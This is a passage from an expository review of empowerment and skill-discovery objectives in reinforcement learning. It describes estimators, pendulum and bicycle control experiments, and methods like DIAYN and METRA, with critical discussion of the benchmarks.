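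The two case studies are demonstrations more than tests of skill. Anthony says he cared less about performance than about keeping the agent within constraints like those of living organisms. He also assumes that an agent treats other creatures as part of the randomness in its world. This suits a game with pursuers only to the extent that their movements have stable probabilities.

### Learning to estimate empowerment

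An agent without a simulator can't try out 1,000 futures before each move. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to estimate empowerment from recorded experience instead. Their method starts from the fact that mutual information is symmetric. One can ask how much an outcome reveals about the actions that led to it:

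I(a; s′ | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s′, s)

Here a is a sequence of K actions, s the starting state and s′ the final state. The second term is the uncertainty that remains about the actions for an ideal guesser who knows both states. This ideal is usually unknown, so Mohamed and Rezende replace it with a trained guesser q, the *decoder*, which takes the two states as input and gives a probability for each action sequence. No decoder can beat the ideal guesser on average, so the result is a lower limit, called a *variational bound*:

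I(a; s′ | s) ≥ H(a | s) + average of log q(a | s′, s)

In the earlier example, the agent chooses left or right and ends up on the opposite side one time in ten, and the true mutual information is 0.53 bits. A decoder that has learned the correct odds of 90:10 gives this value. One that is too cautious, with odds of 70:30, gives 0.36 bits, and one that is too confident, with odds of 99:1, gives 0.32. Training the decoder raises the estimate to the true value. Where training is incomplete, the estimate is too low, so the agent may avoid a place merely because its decoder is poor there.

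The other main component is the *source* ω(a | s), the distribution from which the action sequences come. The algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Record the starting state, the actions and the final state for a batch of the agent's recent experience.
2. Train the decoder to give a high probability to the actions that the agent really took. It predicts them one at a time, each from the two states and the previous action.
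3. Score each sequence by how well the decoder recognises it: u(s, a) is the average of ln q(a | s, s′) over the outcomes of a.
4. Shift the source towards sequences with high scores. The best source is ω(a | s) = exp(β u(s, a)) / Z(s), where Z(s) is the sum of exp(β u(s, a)) over all sequences.
5. Take (1/β) ln Z(s) as the empowerment of state s.

The constant β comes from a limit on how widely the source may spread, which prevents the optimisation from running off to infinity in continuous problems. Adding up Z(s) over all sequences would bring back the exponential cost, so two further networks approximate the last steps. One represents the source, h(a | s), and the other gives a single number ψ(s) for each state. Training minimises the average of

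(β ln q(a | s, s′) − ln h(a | s) − ψ(s))²

and afterwards ψ(s)/β is the estimate. Computing it for a new state takes one pass through a network.

For example, suppose an agent in a dead end has five actions, one that moves it and four that leave it in place. If the agent moved, the decoder is certain which action it took. If it didn't, the decoder gives each of the other four actions a probability of 1/4. With β = 1 and a horizon of one step, Z is 1 + 4 × 1/4 = 2. The logarithm of 2 is 1 bit, the same value as from counting the two reachable cells.

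The agent chooses actions with the one-step greedy rule, not the source distribution. Mohamed and Rezende say their system needs no generative model of the environment. This is true of estimating empowerment, but the greedy rule averages over the states that each action would produce, so the agent needs some way of knowing what those states are.

### Checking the network against exact values

Mohamed and Rezende first compared their estimates of empowerment with exact values from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, in static worlds with at most 400 states. The network's input was a 20 by 20 pixel image. Both methods found the highest empowerment at the centre of a large room, at the centre of a cross-shaped room, and near both doors in a world of two rooms.

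The evidence for the first two rooms is that the maps look alike. For the world of two rooms, the paper also reports a correlation coefficient of 1.00 and an R² of 0.90. These figures would fit estimates that rank the cells almost perfectly but are somewhat too high or too low throughout. Such an error wouldn't affect a greedy agent, which only compares neighbouring states.

The network is meant for worlds too complex for the exact method, but the check covers only worlds that method can handle. Even a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ (roughly 10¹²⁰) possible states, and the exact method would have to allow for all of them. The computation the network needs grows only linearly with the horizon. In worlds with moving objects, Mohamed and Rezende had no exact values for comparison, so they judged the estimates by whether the behaviour made sense.

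### Boxes, keys and predators from learned estimates

All the experiments used a horizon of five steps. The estimated empowerment was low around a fixed box in a room and high around a movable one. With four movable boxes in a row, it was highest around the boxes. One would expect this pattern from an agent that senses the box as well as itself.

Mohamed and Rezende repeated an experiment from the 2013 survey of empowerment, which had used it to discuss what to include in the agent's state. According to them, leaving out the box had severely limited the agent's planning. They argue that learning from pixels avoids this choice, because the agent takes account of every object in view. But the designer still provides the image. If it showed the agent but not the box, the number of distinct states the agent could reach would be the same beside a movable box as far away from it, and the agent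 would no longer be drawn to the box.

The experiment with the key had two rooms with a door between them. Empowerment was highest around the key before the agent had it, and close to the door afterwards. Ji and colleagues' agent instead returned to the centre of its grid. The two results are compatible, because the door gave quick access to both rooms, while the central cell gave the best access to the regions that the key opened.

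In another world, lava flowed from a source at the bottom of a maze and would eventually have filled it. The agent had nine actions, including laying bricks. Following the greedy rule, it built a wall across the entrance to a corridor and stayed behind it. It also walled itself off in a single straight corridor.

The last experiment moved from grids to a 3D physics simulation in which a predator chased the agent. Both were spheres rolling on a surface with friction, and the agent acted by applying a force in any horizontal direction. Its input was the position, velocity and angular momentum of both spheres, rather than an image. When the predator caught the agent, the simulation moved the agent to a random location. Different choices that ended in capture therefore led to the same unpredictable result, so empowerment was highest away from the predator, and the agent learned to escape.

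Mohamed and Rezende support these results with maps and example paths. They don't report how often the agent escaped or blocked the lava, or how an agent with another objective would have done.

### Tools

Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi at the University of Hertfordshire have since tested whether empowerment helps an agent learn to use tools. In *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent had to push a can into a waste bin on a 10 by 10 grid. It lost one point for every step until the can was in the bin. In some runs it also received a small bonus proportional to its empowerment, so it was following an intrinsic objective alongside the task reward.

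The bonus was either full empowerment, which counts all the different states the agent can bring about, or *object empowerment*, which counts only the different positions of the can. In the first world, the agent could push the can directly or fetch a picker, a tool that holds the can and makes it easier to steer. The fastest solution used the picker and took 15 steps. With a horizon of six steps, the agent's object empowerment averaged 0.6 bits over all states without the picker and 1.4 bits with it.

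The horizon again determined where the bonus would draw the agent. With a one-step horizon, object empowerment was 1 bit next to the can and zero everywhere else, so the bonus would have drawn the agent past the picker to the can. With a six-step horizon, object empowerment was 4.3 bits next to the picker and 3.6 bits next to the can, equivalent to roughly 20 and 12 possible positions of the can.

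In the second world, the agent started out holding either the picker or a broom, which can push the can but not hold it. The table gives the average number of episodes, over 10 runs in the first world, before the agent's performance settled near the optimum.

| | Task reward only | With full empowerment | With object empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picker, to be fetched | 37,438 | 31,003 | 28,841 |
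| Picker, already held | 15,555 | not tested | 11,672 |
| Broom, already held | 52,872 | not tested | 37,658 |

Object empowerment shortened learning by 23 to 29 per cent. In the first world, its advantage over full empowerment was smaller than the typical variation between runs, so it is uncertain which bonus is better there. Rasheed and colleagues suggest that full empowerment may have been slower because empowerment is low at the bin, which would have discouraged the agent from finishing the task.

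The two measures can also rank the tools differently. Average object empowerment at three steps was 0.52 bits with the picker, 0.28 with the broom and 0.23 with neither, which matches how quickly the agents learned. But full empowerment at longer horizons can be higher with the broom, because the agent can leave the can in one place and take the broom to another. The picker never lets go of the can, so it allows fewer combinations.

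*Object Empowerment-Driven Tool Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by Rasheed, Polani and colleagues, used MiniHack, a set of grid worlds based on the dungeon game NetHack. In one of them, the agent had to push a boulder that lay behind a locked door. It could open the door with a key or destroy it with an axe. Neither tool acts on the boulder itself, but both gave the agent influence over it at horizons of seven steps or more, which gave it time to get through the door and push.

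An agent standing at the door with either the key or the axe has 1 bit of influence over the door, because it can leave it closed or clear the way. With the key, the agent keeps this influence because it can lock the door again, but with the axe, its influence falls to zero after the first use. An agent that followed only its empowerment over the door would therefore carry the axe there and never swing it. Similarly, in a simpler task about felling a tree, the empowerment bonus only draws the agent to the axe and then to the tree, and the task reward gives it a reason to chop.

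Agents with the bonus again learned faster than those without it. In a task that required destroying two objects, agents without the bonus often got stuck after learning to destroy one. But the designers built much of the solution into the bonus. They specified which objects mattered, selected the tool with the most influence over them, and in one experiment chose a horizon at which the values peaked at the tool's location. Rasheed and colleagues have not yet compared object empowerment with a bonus for novelty or curiosity, so any extra reward along the way may have produced some of the improvement.

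## Balancing pendulums and bicycles from a model

One can count the places an agent can reach in a grid, but not the states a pendulum can reach, because its angle and speed vary continuously and every slightly different push leaves it in a slightly different state. In 2008, Klyubin and colleagues solved this problem for a cart and pole by dividing its states into a finite number of cells. Later researchers worked with continuous states directly, and many of them started with the pendulum. Their agents need a model, which may be the exact equations of motion or a network trained on experience. How much of the model the designer supplied varies, even between experiments in the same paper.

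### How a push carries information

Suppose an agent gives a pendulum one push, waits, and then senses its state. If the push is small, its later effect is proportional to its size:

later reading = gain × push + noise

The gain is the factor by which the effect has grown or shrunk in the meantime. The noise is a random error that limits how finely the agent can tell results apart. If the error has a normal, or Gaussian, distribution, engineers call this a linear Gaussian channel, and its capacity is

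C = ½ log₂(1 + gain² × power / noise)

Here power is the average squared size of the pushes and noise is the variance of the error.

For a pendulum, the gain depends on where the push happens. Near the upright position, gravity pulls the pendulum further from balance, so a small angle θ from the vertical follows θ″ = ω²θ, where ω is the natural frequency. Near the hanging position, gravity pulls it back, and θ″ = −ω²θ. A push that adds u to the speed has these effects after t seconds:

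- upright: u sinh(ωt)/ω on the angle and u cosh(ωt) on the speed
- hanging: u sin(ωt)/ω on the angle and u cos(ωt) on the speed

This example uses a natural frequency of 3 radians per second, roughly that of a pendulum one metre long. The agent looks one second ahead, its pushes have a power of 1, and its readings of angle and speed each have a noise variance of 1. The squared gain is the sum of the squares of a push's effects on angle and speed.

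| | Effect of a unit push on the angle | Effect on the speed | Gain² | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 3.34 | 10.07 | 112.5 | 3.4 bits |
| Hanging | 0.05 | −0.99 | 0.98 | 0.5 bits |

The agent can in effect choose between 10 or 11 distinct results when the pendulum is at the top, and between fewer than two when it is at the bottom. The difference comes from instability. Gravity magnifies a small push at the top, so the agent can send the pendulum many different ways with little effort, while a hanging pendulum only swings back. The approximation exaggerates how much gravity magnifies pushes this large, because gravity's turning force on a real pendulum stops increasing once the pendulum is horizontal.

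The result also depends on where the noise enters. In the example, the error arises when the agent reads its sensors, after gravity has magnified the push. If the error instead disturbed the pendulum at the moment of the push, gravity would magnify the error too. Both positions would then offer 0.5 bits, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the top.

### Several pushes and a limited motor

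An agent that pushes repeatedly has a table of gains, one for each combination of push and sensed quantity. Singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, turns this table into channels that don't interfere with each other, with gains σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The agent divides its total power among them by *water-filling*, which gives more power to the stronger channels and none to those too weak to be worth using. The capacity is ½ Σ log₂(1 + σᵢ² pᵢ / noise), where pᵢ is the power given to channel i.

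Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024) use this calculation in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* for a general family of empowerment measures. They point out that the calculation links empowerment to a system's Lyapunov exponents, the rates at which neighbouring trajectories separate. In the linear pendulum, trajectories near the top separate by a factor of about 20 every second, and each extra second of looking ahead adds about 4.3 bits to empowerment.

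With several channels, the amount of power can change which state has higher empowerment. Suppose one state has one channel with a squared gain of 100, and another has two channels with squared gains of 9. With a power of 1 and unit noise, the first state's empowerment is 3.3 bits and the second's is 2.5. With a power of 10, the values are 5.0 and 5.5, so the order reverses. Salge and colleagues found such inversions in the pendulum. As they raised the power limit, a new ridge of locally high empowerment appeared around the hanging position. A greedy agent with a strong motor might therefore behave differently from one with a weak motor, although both follow the same objective.

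### A pendulum, a bicycle and a gymnast

In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) used the exact equations of motion without linearising them. They gave each agent a few actions and listed every sequence of three or five actions. The equations predict one end state for each sequence, and they spread this state into a Gaussian distribution. They then drew 200 random points from each distribution and averaged how much more likely each point was under its own sequence's distribution than under the mixture of all the distributions. This *Monte Carlo* estimate supplies the scores that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs. Each agent chose its actions using the greedy rule.

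Jung and colleagues used a metre-long pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it in one go. Holding the pendulum horizontal takes a torque of 9.8 newton metres, and the motor produced at most 5, so the agent had to swing it back and forth first. From the hanging position, the agent swung the pendulum up and balanced it for the rest of the 20-second run. It had no target and looked only 0.6 seconds ahead, comparing 125 sequences of three 0.2-second steps. Even so, its movements were nearly the same as the best behaviour the researchers computed for the explicit goal of reaching the top as fast as possible.

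The bicycle moved at 10 kilometres an hour and fell over unless the rider steered or shifted weight. The agent could move the rider's weight two centimetres to either side, turn the handlebar either way, or do nothing. Once the bicycle leaned more than 12 degrees, the simulation treated it as fallen and actions had no further effect, so empowerment was zero. Jung and colleagues tried 143 starting positions, with leans of up to 10 degrees and various speeds of falling. The agent kept the bicycle going for 20 seconds from a wide range of them, but the paper charts the outcomes without giving an overall success rate. Many of the failures started from positions no rider could have recovered from. One failure came from sampling error and disappeared with more samples.

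The acrobot is a two-part pendulum that resembles a gymnast on a high bar, with a motor only at the hips. The agent swung it up from a hang into a handstand and held it there, but Jung and colleagues had given the agent more than the equations. Full torque in either direction can swing the acrobot up but can't hold it still, so they added a third action, "balance", which used a conventional controller they had designed for the handstand. That controller is useful only very close to the top. The agent found its own way there and chose when to use the controller, but the fine corrections that kept the acrobot balanced came largely from the designers.

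### Why there has to be noise

Without noise, each size of push would produce a distinguishable result, so a continuous range of pushes could carry an unlimited number of bits. Empowerment would then be infinite in every state where the agent's actions had any effect, and it couldn't be used to rank those states. The objection is that researchers avoid this only by adding noise, or limiting power, in amounts they choose.

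Jung and colleagues reply that the noise can represent the limited precision of an agent's actions or sensors, and that any physical robot has such limits. This justifies including some noise, but the amount still matters. The table repeats the pendulum illustration with three amounts of sensor noise.

| Typical error in each reading | Upright | Hanging |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 bits | 0.01 bits |
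| 1 | 3.41 bits | 0.49 bits |
| 0.1 | 6.73 bits | 3.32 bits |

Smaller errors raise both values without limit, but the gap between them settles at about 3.4 bits, so the value at the top stays higher. An agent with a fixed list of actions has a limit on its empowerment, which was 6.97 bits for Jung and colleagues' pendulum agent with its 125 action sequences. If there is too little noise, the agent can tell all the outcomes apart, so every state reaches the limit and empowerment gives the agent no reason to prefer one state to another. It can't tell any outcomes apart if there is too much noise. Jung and colleagues say they know no better method than trial and error for setting the noise, the time step and the horizon together. They settled on a noise variance of 0.01 for the pendulum and the acrobot and 0.001 for the bicycle.

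A power limit is easier to justify, since motors have one, but it works only when there is also noise. In *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017), Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby computed capacities for simulated linear systems at powers of up to 10 watts and horizons of up to 10 seconds. The capacity stayed finite even as they made the systems respond faster and faster. Continuous worlds therefore pose no mathematical difficulty, although the designer's settings still affect which states rank highest.

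### Learning the equations

In the runs described so far, Jung and colleagues gave the agent the dynamics. They then repeated the pendulum task, but not the bicycle or acrobot tasks, with an agent that had to learn the dynamics. So the common claim that early empowerment research assumed known dynamics is only partly right.

The agent learned by Gaussian process regression, which fits smooth functions to data and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It used ten models, one for each of the two state variables under each of the five actions, and retrained them after every ten steps. Because empowerment gives no incentive to explore, Jung and colleagues added one. When the model was uncertain about an action's result, they raised that action's score towards the highest possible empowerment, so the agent tried unfamiliar actions first and relied on its estimates later.

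The agent reached the region around the top after about 250 steps, and its performance settled after three episodes of 500 steps. Jung and colleagues compared it with RMAX, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that was given an explicit goal and treated every unvisited part of the state space as worth a visit. RMAX took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the states, but finished with a somewhat better score on that goal. The difference in speed came partly from how the two agents learned, since RMAX learned each cell of its grid separately, whereas the empowerment agent's Gaussian processes generalised from a few samples to the rest of the smooth system. Jung and colleagues explain that they couldn't give RMAX the same kind of model for its costs, because the cost was flat almost everywhere and the model would have predicted too early that there was no goal.

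In *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017), Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues extended model learning to richer sensors. Like Mohamed and Rezende, they trained a decoder to guess actions from outcomes, but they sampled the outcomes from a model through which they could calculate gradients. They used the resulting estimates to train a policy for high total empowerment over many steps, with a penalty that kept its actions close to a standard random distribution. After training, the policy network outputs each action directly, without computing empowerment, and is fast enough for real-time control.

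Karl and colleagues supplied the equations for their pendulum, and the trained policy reliably swung it up. In their other three experiments, a network learned the model from data. It compressed the sensor readings into an internal state and learned how actions changed that state.

- One ball in a box moved towards the centre, while a ball with random controls tended to get stuck at the walls. Empowerment was constant in the middle, where no wall was within reach.
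- Four balls, each with its own controller and 40 laser distance readings, avoided the walls and one another but stayed closer together than balls that moved at random. Laser readings change more when another ball is near, so a ball had more influence over what it sensed when it had company.
- A simulated two-legged robot kept its balance. After a fall it could still move its legs, but with little effect on anything else.

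Karl and colleagues support these results with maps, distributions and image sequences rather than success rates, and they leave tests on physical machines to future work. The behaviour of the four balls follows from the choice of sensor, since with position readings alone they would have no reason to stay close.

### A linear channel inside a network

A trained decoder gives only a lower limit on empowerment, and it can be slow and unstable to train. Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, took another route. They trained networks to describe the world in such a way that the formula for the linear Gaussian channel applies. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, developed the method further and tested it against earlier ones. It works as follows:

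1. One network encodes an observation as a short list of numbers, and another does the same for a whole sequence of actions.
2. A third network takes the encoded starting state and produces a table of gains, G.
3. Multiplying G by the encoded actions gives a prediction of the encoded final state. Training reduces the error of this prediction and makes sure that the original observations and actions remain recoverable from their codes.
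4. The singular values of G and the water-filling rule give the empowerment of the starting state.
5. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy with this value as its only reward.

The prediction is linear in the actions but not in the starting state, so each state can have its own gains. The agent is given no equations, but it is given fixed amounts of noise and power, which apply to the encoded quantities rather than to angles or torques. The estimate in bits therefore depends partly on the scale the networks happen to learn. It is unbiased, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, only if the encoded world behaves like the assumed channel. Their printed formula also uses each singular value where the standard formula uses its square.

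In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the new method and those of Mohamed and Rezende and of Karl and colleagues all brought a ball to the middle of a box. On the pendulum, only the new method consistently reached and held the upright position. This conflicts with Karl and colleagues' report of reliable swing-ups, perhaps because Karl's team had used the exact equations. Karl's method still gave the upright position a high value in Zhao's test, so its weakness there was more in turning the estimate into stable behaviour.

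The new method also worked from images of 64 by 64 pixels. The agent received two consecutive frames, because a single image doesn't show speed, and it learned to swing the pendulum up from the bottom and balance it. From the same images, Mohamed and Rezende's method failed to give the upright position a high value. On a cart and pole, the agent performed about as well in the end with the empowerment reward as with rewards for keeping the pole upright, and it learned about as fast as with a reward that grew steadily as the pole approached the vertical. With a horizon of 64 steps, the method also kept a one-legged hopping robot standing for an evaluation run of 200 steps. The robot fell when it took random actions, the only comparison made in that experiment. Later researchers have used the method as a baseline in harder environments.

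### Disturbances and planning

A linear channel describes an open-loop sequence of pushes, one chosen in advance, so it describes balancing poorly. In the pendulum example, a disturbance of 0.1 radians per second at the top grows tenfold within a second, and only an agent that watches and corrects can cancel it. In *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (2025), Tiomkin, Salge and Polani propose a measure that accounts for feedback. They report that it is more robust in noisy environments, particularly in delicate situations, and their examples include a test environment called Race. The measure also lets an agent adapt the solution of a predictable problem to a version with noise, disruption and occasional opposition, which they call "empowerment cushioning".

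In *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimate empowerment by imagining pushes around the sequence of actions that the agent plans to take. With the dynamics given, they search for the plan with the highest capacity. The agent carries out the first action and plans again. Earlier controllers centred the imagined pushes on a passive trajectory, in which the agent does nothing, and then used a separate rule to pick the real action.

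They started each system hanging down and measured how much of the time it spent within 0.1 radians of upright after the initial swing-up. The table shows the range across four planning algorithms, each averaged over ten runs.

| | Empowerment alone | Empowerment plus a task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 23–59% | 78–100% |
| Cart and pole | 22–81% | 60–100% |
| Double pendulum | 0–3% | 0–86% |

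The task reward was 1 when the pendulum was upright and 0 otherwise. This reward alone failed on all three systems, because a planner that starts at the bottom almost never finds a sequence of actions that gets any reward. Empowerment led the agent towards the top, and the reward then kept it there. Only two of the four planners succeeded on the double pendulum, even with both empowerment and the reward.

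These figures are less encouraging than the earlier demonstrations, which mostly showed successful runs. Chung and colleagues also found that the method was highly sensitive to the horizon, and that longer horizons were not always better. The method needed many more simulated trials than planning with a well-designed task reward.

### Did the benchmarks choose the answer?

Control engineers use balancing a pendulum upright as a test because it is hard and useful, and the upright position also happens to have high empowerment. Success at this task might therefore reflect the choice of task more than the objective. Jung and colleagues raise this problem themselves, noting that an empowerment-driven agent would fail if the goal were to hold the pendulum at a slant, even if the motor could hold it there.

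They answer that a slanting target seems unnatural unless someone has specified it, whereas balance is the obvious thing to do with a pendulum. This relies on the same intuition that led people to pick the benchmark. Their more informative answer is that the tasks they studied are "survival-type scenarios", in which the agent has to stay away from states where its actions no longer matter. In smooth systems of this kind, empowerment rises gradually towards the safe region, so an agent can follow the increase without looking far ahead.

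In some of the tests, however, the programmer decided where actions stop mattering. The bicycle's empowerment falls to zero at 12 degrees because the simulation makes a fall permanent, while a real rider could get up again. Similarly, in Jung and colleagues' introductory example of a taxi on a 5 by 5 grid, empowerment with a passenger on board was higher near the destination, partly because a delivery ended the episode and returned the taxi to the centre. The pendulum is better evidence because its simulation has no such rule. Given suitable noise and power, the agent's preference for the top comes from gravity.

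Zhao and colleagues treat stabilising behaviour as an "essential property" of empowerment and judge estimates by whether they produce it. That is a reasonable way to compare estimators on a pendulum, where a separate calculation confirms that empowerment is highest in the upright position. But researchers who reject estimates that don't lead to balance can't then count balance as a discovery about the objective.

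This problem doesn't arise when empowerment and the benchmark reward favor different behavior. The standard reward for Karl and colleagues' two-legged robot favors moving forward quickly and penalizes falling. Their empowerment-driven agent learned to balance but not to walk. Chung and colleagues dropped a hopping robot from a height and let it recover with empowerment as its only objective. It got up and stayed stable, but in a crouch, which to their surprise gave it more control than standing straight.

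## Learning to walk through skill discovery

The legged robots driven by empowerment in those experiments learned to stand or balance, but not to walk. Most reports of agents that walk, run or hop without a task reward come from *skill discovery*, in which one network learns many behaviours that an observer can tell apart. These methods increase effective empowerment, or a closely related quantity, rather than seeking states with high potential empowerment.

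The literature often merges empowerment and skill discovery. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe empowerment as a drive towards states where the agent has the most control, and they put skill discovery in the same category. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, say their own method can be interpreted as maximising the empowerment of a higher-level agent whose actions are the skills. Ji and colleagues say that skill learning is not empowerment. The distinction affects what the walking is evidence for, because the walking came from a requirement that behaviours differ from one another, and nothing in the training compared one state's options with another's.

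### Rewarding recognisable behaviour

Most skill-discovery methods share a training loop:

1. Return the body to its starting position and draw a skill z at random. The skill may be a number from 1 to 50, say, or a direction in space.
2. Let the policy act for one episode. The policy is a single network that receives the current state and z, and z stays the same throughout the episode.
3. Train a classifier, q(z | s), to name the skill from the states the body reached.
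4. Reward the policy for each state according to how confidently the classifier names the right skill.
5. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm and start again.

The classifier does the job of Mohamed and Rezende's decoder, but it guesses which skill was active instead of which actions the agent took. Eysenbach and colleagues use the reward

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

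where p(z) is the probability of drawing the skill. With 50 equally likely skills and logarithms to base 2, a state that gives the skill away completely earns 5.64 bits. A state that leaves the classifier 50 per cent sure of the right skill earns 4.64, and one that leaves it guessing earns nothing. The average reward is a lower limit on the mutual information between skill and state.

Gaits develop from small chance differences between skills. If skill 7 happens to tip the body forward slightly more often than the others do, the classifier learns to associate a forward tilt with skill 7. The policy then receives more reward under that skill when it tips the body further forward, which also makes the skill easier to classify. Because the same changes improve the results of both networks, training is more stable than in methods that set two networks against each other.

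### From grid worlds to running bodies

In 2016, Karol Gregor, Danilo Rezende and Daan Wierstra introduced an early version of this loop, called Variational Intrinsic Control, and tested it in grid worlds. Their classifier used only the final state of an episode. The method also learned how often to draw each skill, much as the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm shifts probability towards the most distinctive action sequences.

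That step is correct when the behaviours are fixed, but here the agent is still learning them. If the classifier gives one skill a probability of 90 per cent and another 10 per cent, the update makes the agent practise the first nine times as often, so the second has little chance to improve. When Eysenbach and colleagues added learned probabilities to their own method, the effective number of skills fell about tenfold. Their method, called DIAYN after the initials of the paper's title, keeps all skills equally likely. It also scores every state instead of only the last, and gives the policy a small bonus for acting randomly.

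"Diversity Is All You Need" tested DIAYN on three simulated bodies from a standard benchmark set. The half-cheetah and the one-legged hopper can move only forwards and backwards, while the four-legged ant can go anywhere on a plane. After training, each skill was scored with the benchmark's usual task reward, which the agent had never received.

| | What the skills did | Score on the usual task | Typical score of agents trained on that task |
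|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Balanced, hopped both ways, dived | 1,000 or more for skills that hopped or stood for the whole episode | 1,000–3,000 |
| Half-cheetah | Ran both ways at various speeds, flipped, fell over | About −100 for flips and running in place, much more for running forwards | 1,000–5,000 |
| Ant | Jumped, walked in curves | No skill above 1,000 | 700–2,000 |

The half-cheetah's result is the clearest because its high scores came from running. The hopper could score 1,000 by standing still for the whole episode, while the skills that aggressively hopped forwards scored between 100 and 1,000. An untrained ant that did nothing also scored about 1,000, because its task includes a survival bonus. No ant skill walked in a straight line. The objective doesn't favor a straight path over a curved one if the classifier can tell them apart.

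The hopper's balance also depended partly on the rule for ending episodes and on a constant in the reward, −log p(z), that the designers matched to that rule. The standard simulation ends the episode when the hopper falls. Without the constant, every reward would be zero or negative, so the best policy would be to fall immediately and avoid further negative rewards. With it, the reward is positive whenever the classifier does better than chance, so a hopper that stays up longer collects more reward. Eysenbach and colleagues explain that this encourages the agent to stay alive, and they suggest removing the constant for tasks where finishing early is desirable.

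*Harnessing Distribution Ratio Estimators for Learning Agents with Quality and Diversity* (2020) used a related objective, training a group of separate policies only to differ from one another. These policies also learned to hop and walk in the standard Hopper and Walker simulations, with the task reward set to zero at every step. Histograms of the bodies' speeds over a few runs show that the policies moved, but give little indication of how reliably or how well.

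### When a change of posture is enough

An agent can earn a high reward from the classifier without going anywhere. The mutual information between skill and state can't exceed the entropy of the skill, which is 5.64 bits for 50 skills. Suppose an ant holds one leg at 50 slightly different angles, one for each skill. The simulator reports joint angles precisely, so a good classifier can identify every skill. The ant therefore earns close to the maximum, and would earn no more by walking in 50 different directions.

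Eysenbach and colleagues recognised the problem and addressed it mainly with the bonus for random actions. Random movements blur fine distinctions, so a skill that acts randomly is recognisable only if it has a region of states to itself, well away from the others. In a test with a point moving in a box, a larger bonus made the skills cover more of the box, until their actions became too random for the classifier to tell the skills apart. In another test, the agent started in a narrow hallway leading to a large room. The skills overlapped in the hallway and spread out once they reached the room, even though the early steps earned little reward.

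A more direct remedy is to restrict the classifier's input. Eysenbach and colleagues did this for a task in which the ant had to visit the corners of a four-metre square. They trained one set of skills with a classifier that received only the ant's centre of mass, so a change of posture had little effect on the classifier's input unless it moved the whole body. These skills helped more with the task than skills from the unrestricted method, but the designers had chosen position as the thing that mattered, just as they do when they restrict empowerment to the position of a box or a can.

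In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) later found that DIAYN and similar methods often settled on static behaviours and covered little ground, even with the ant. This doesn't quite contradict the earlier results. Eysenbach and colleagues used episodes of up to 1,000 steps and an ant described by 111 numbers, whereas Park and colleagues used 200 steps and 29 numbers. The measures differed too. A few good running skills out of 50 are enough to show that running can emerge, even if the full set covers little of the floor.

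### Making skills travel

Park and colleagues trace the shortcut to mutual information itself, which depends on whether two outcomes are distinguishable, not on how far apart they are. Multiplying every distance in the world by ten would leave the mutual information unchanged. Their method, METRA, replaces it with a measure that grows with distance, where the distance between two states is the smallest number of time steps the agent needs to get from one to the other. Earlier methods had used ordinary distance between the numbers that describe a state. That works for coordinates but not for camera images, where a large difference in pixels need not mean a large difference in position.

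METRA learns a map φ that turns each state into a point in a space with few dimensions. States one time step apart may lie at most one unit apart on the map, and training stretches the map as far as this limit allows. A skill z is a direction on the map, and the reward for moving from state s to state s′ is the progress made in that direction:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

The intermediate terms cancel over an episode, leaving a total reward of (φ(final state) − φ(first state)) · z, so swinging a leg out and back earns nothing overall. In a 200-step episode, an ant that takes five steps to reach a pose and then holds it can earn at most 5, while one that keeps moving away from its starting point can earn up to 200. A new posture is only a few steps away from the old one, but the far side of the floor may be hundreds of steps away, so training favours policies that keep travelling.

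Park and colleagues tried METRA on five simulated environments:

| | What the agent received | Skills | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 29 numbers | 2-dimensional directions | 200 |
| Half-cheetah | 18 numbers | 16 separate skills | 200 |
| Quadruped | Camera images | 4-dimensional directions | 400 |
| Humanoid | Camera images | 2-dimensional directions | 400 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | Camera images | 24 separate skills | 50 |

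For the four bodies that can travel, the researchers ran 48 randomly chosen skills and counted how many unit squares of floor (or unit lengths of track, for the half-cheetah) the body visited. They repeated the training with eight random seeds. METRA had the best coverage in most of the environments, and it was the only skill-discovery method tested that learned to move the quadruped and the humanoid around from 64-by-64-pixel images. In the kitchen, the researchers counted how many of six tasks, such as opening a cabinet or moving a kettle, the skills happened to complete.

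The two-dimensional map for the ant and the humanoid came to represent position on the floor, though nobody had programmed it to. States can be furthest apart in time when they differ in position, so position is the best use of a small map. When trained with separate skills instead of directions, the half-cheetah also learned to do backflips and hold static poses.

The map lets a user send the agent to a goal without further training. The direction from the current state's point on the map to the goal's point is a skill the policy can already carry out. Park and colleagues compared METRA with three other methods on five goal-reaching tasks, and METRA did best on all of them.

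Coverage does not measure gait, so a humanoid that crawls or rolls across ten squares scores the same as one that walks across them upright. It also favours methods built to travel far, much as the pendulum benchmark favours an objective that ranks the upright position highest. The goal-reaching results are better evidence that the skills are useful, although four of those five tasks also rewarded reaching a location.

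### How much of this is mutual information

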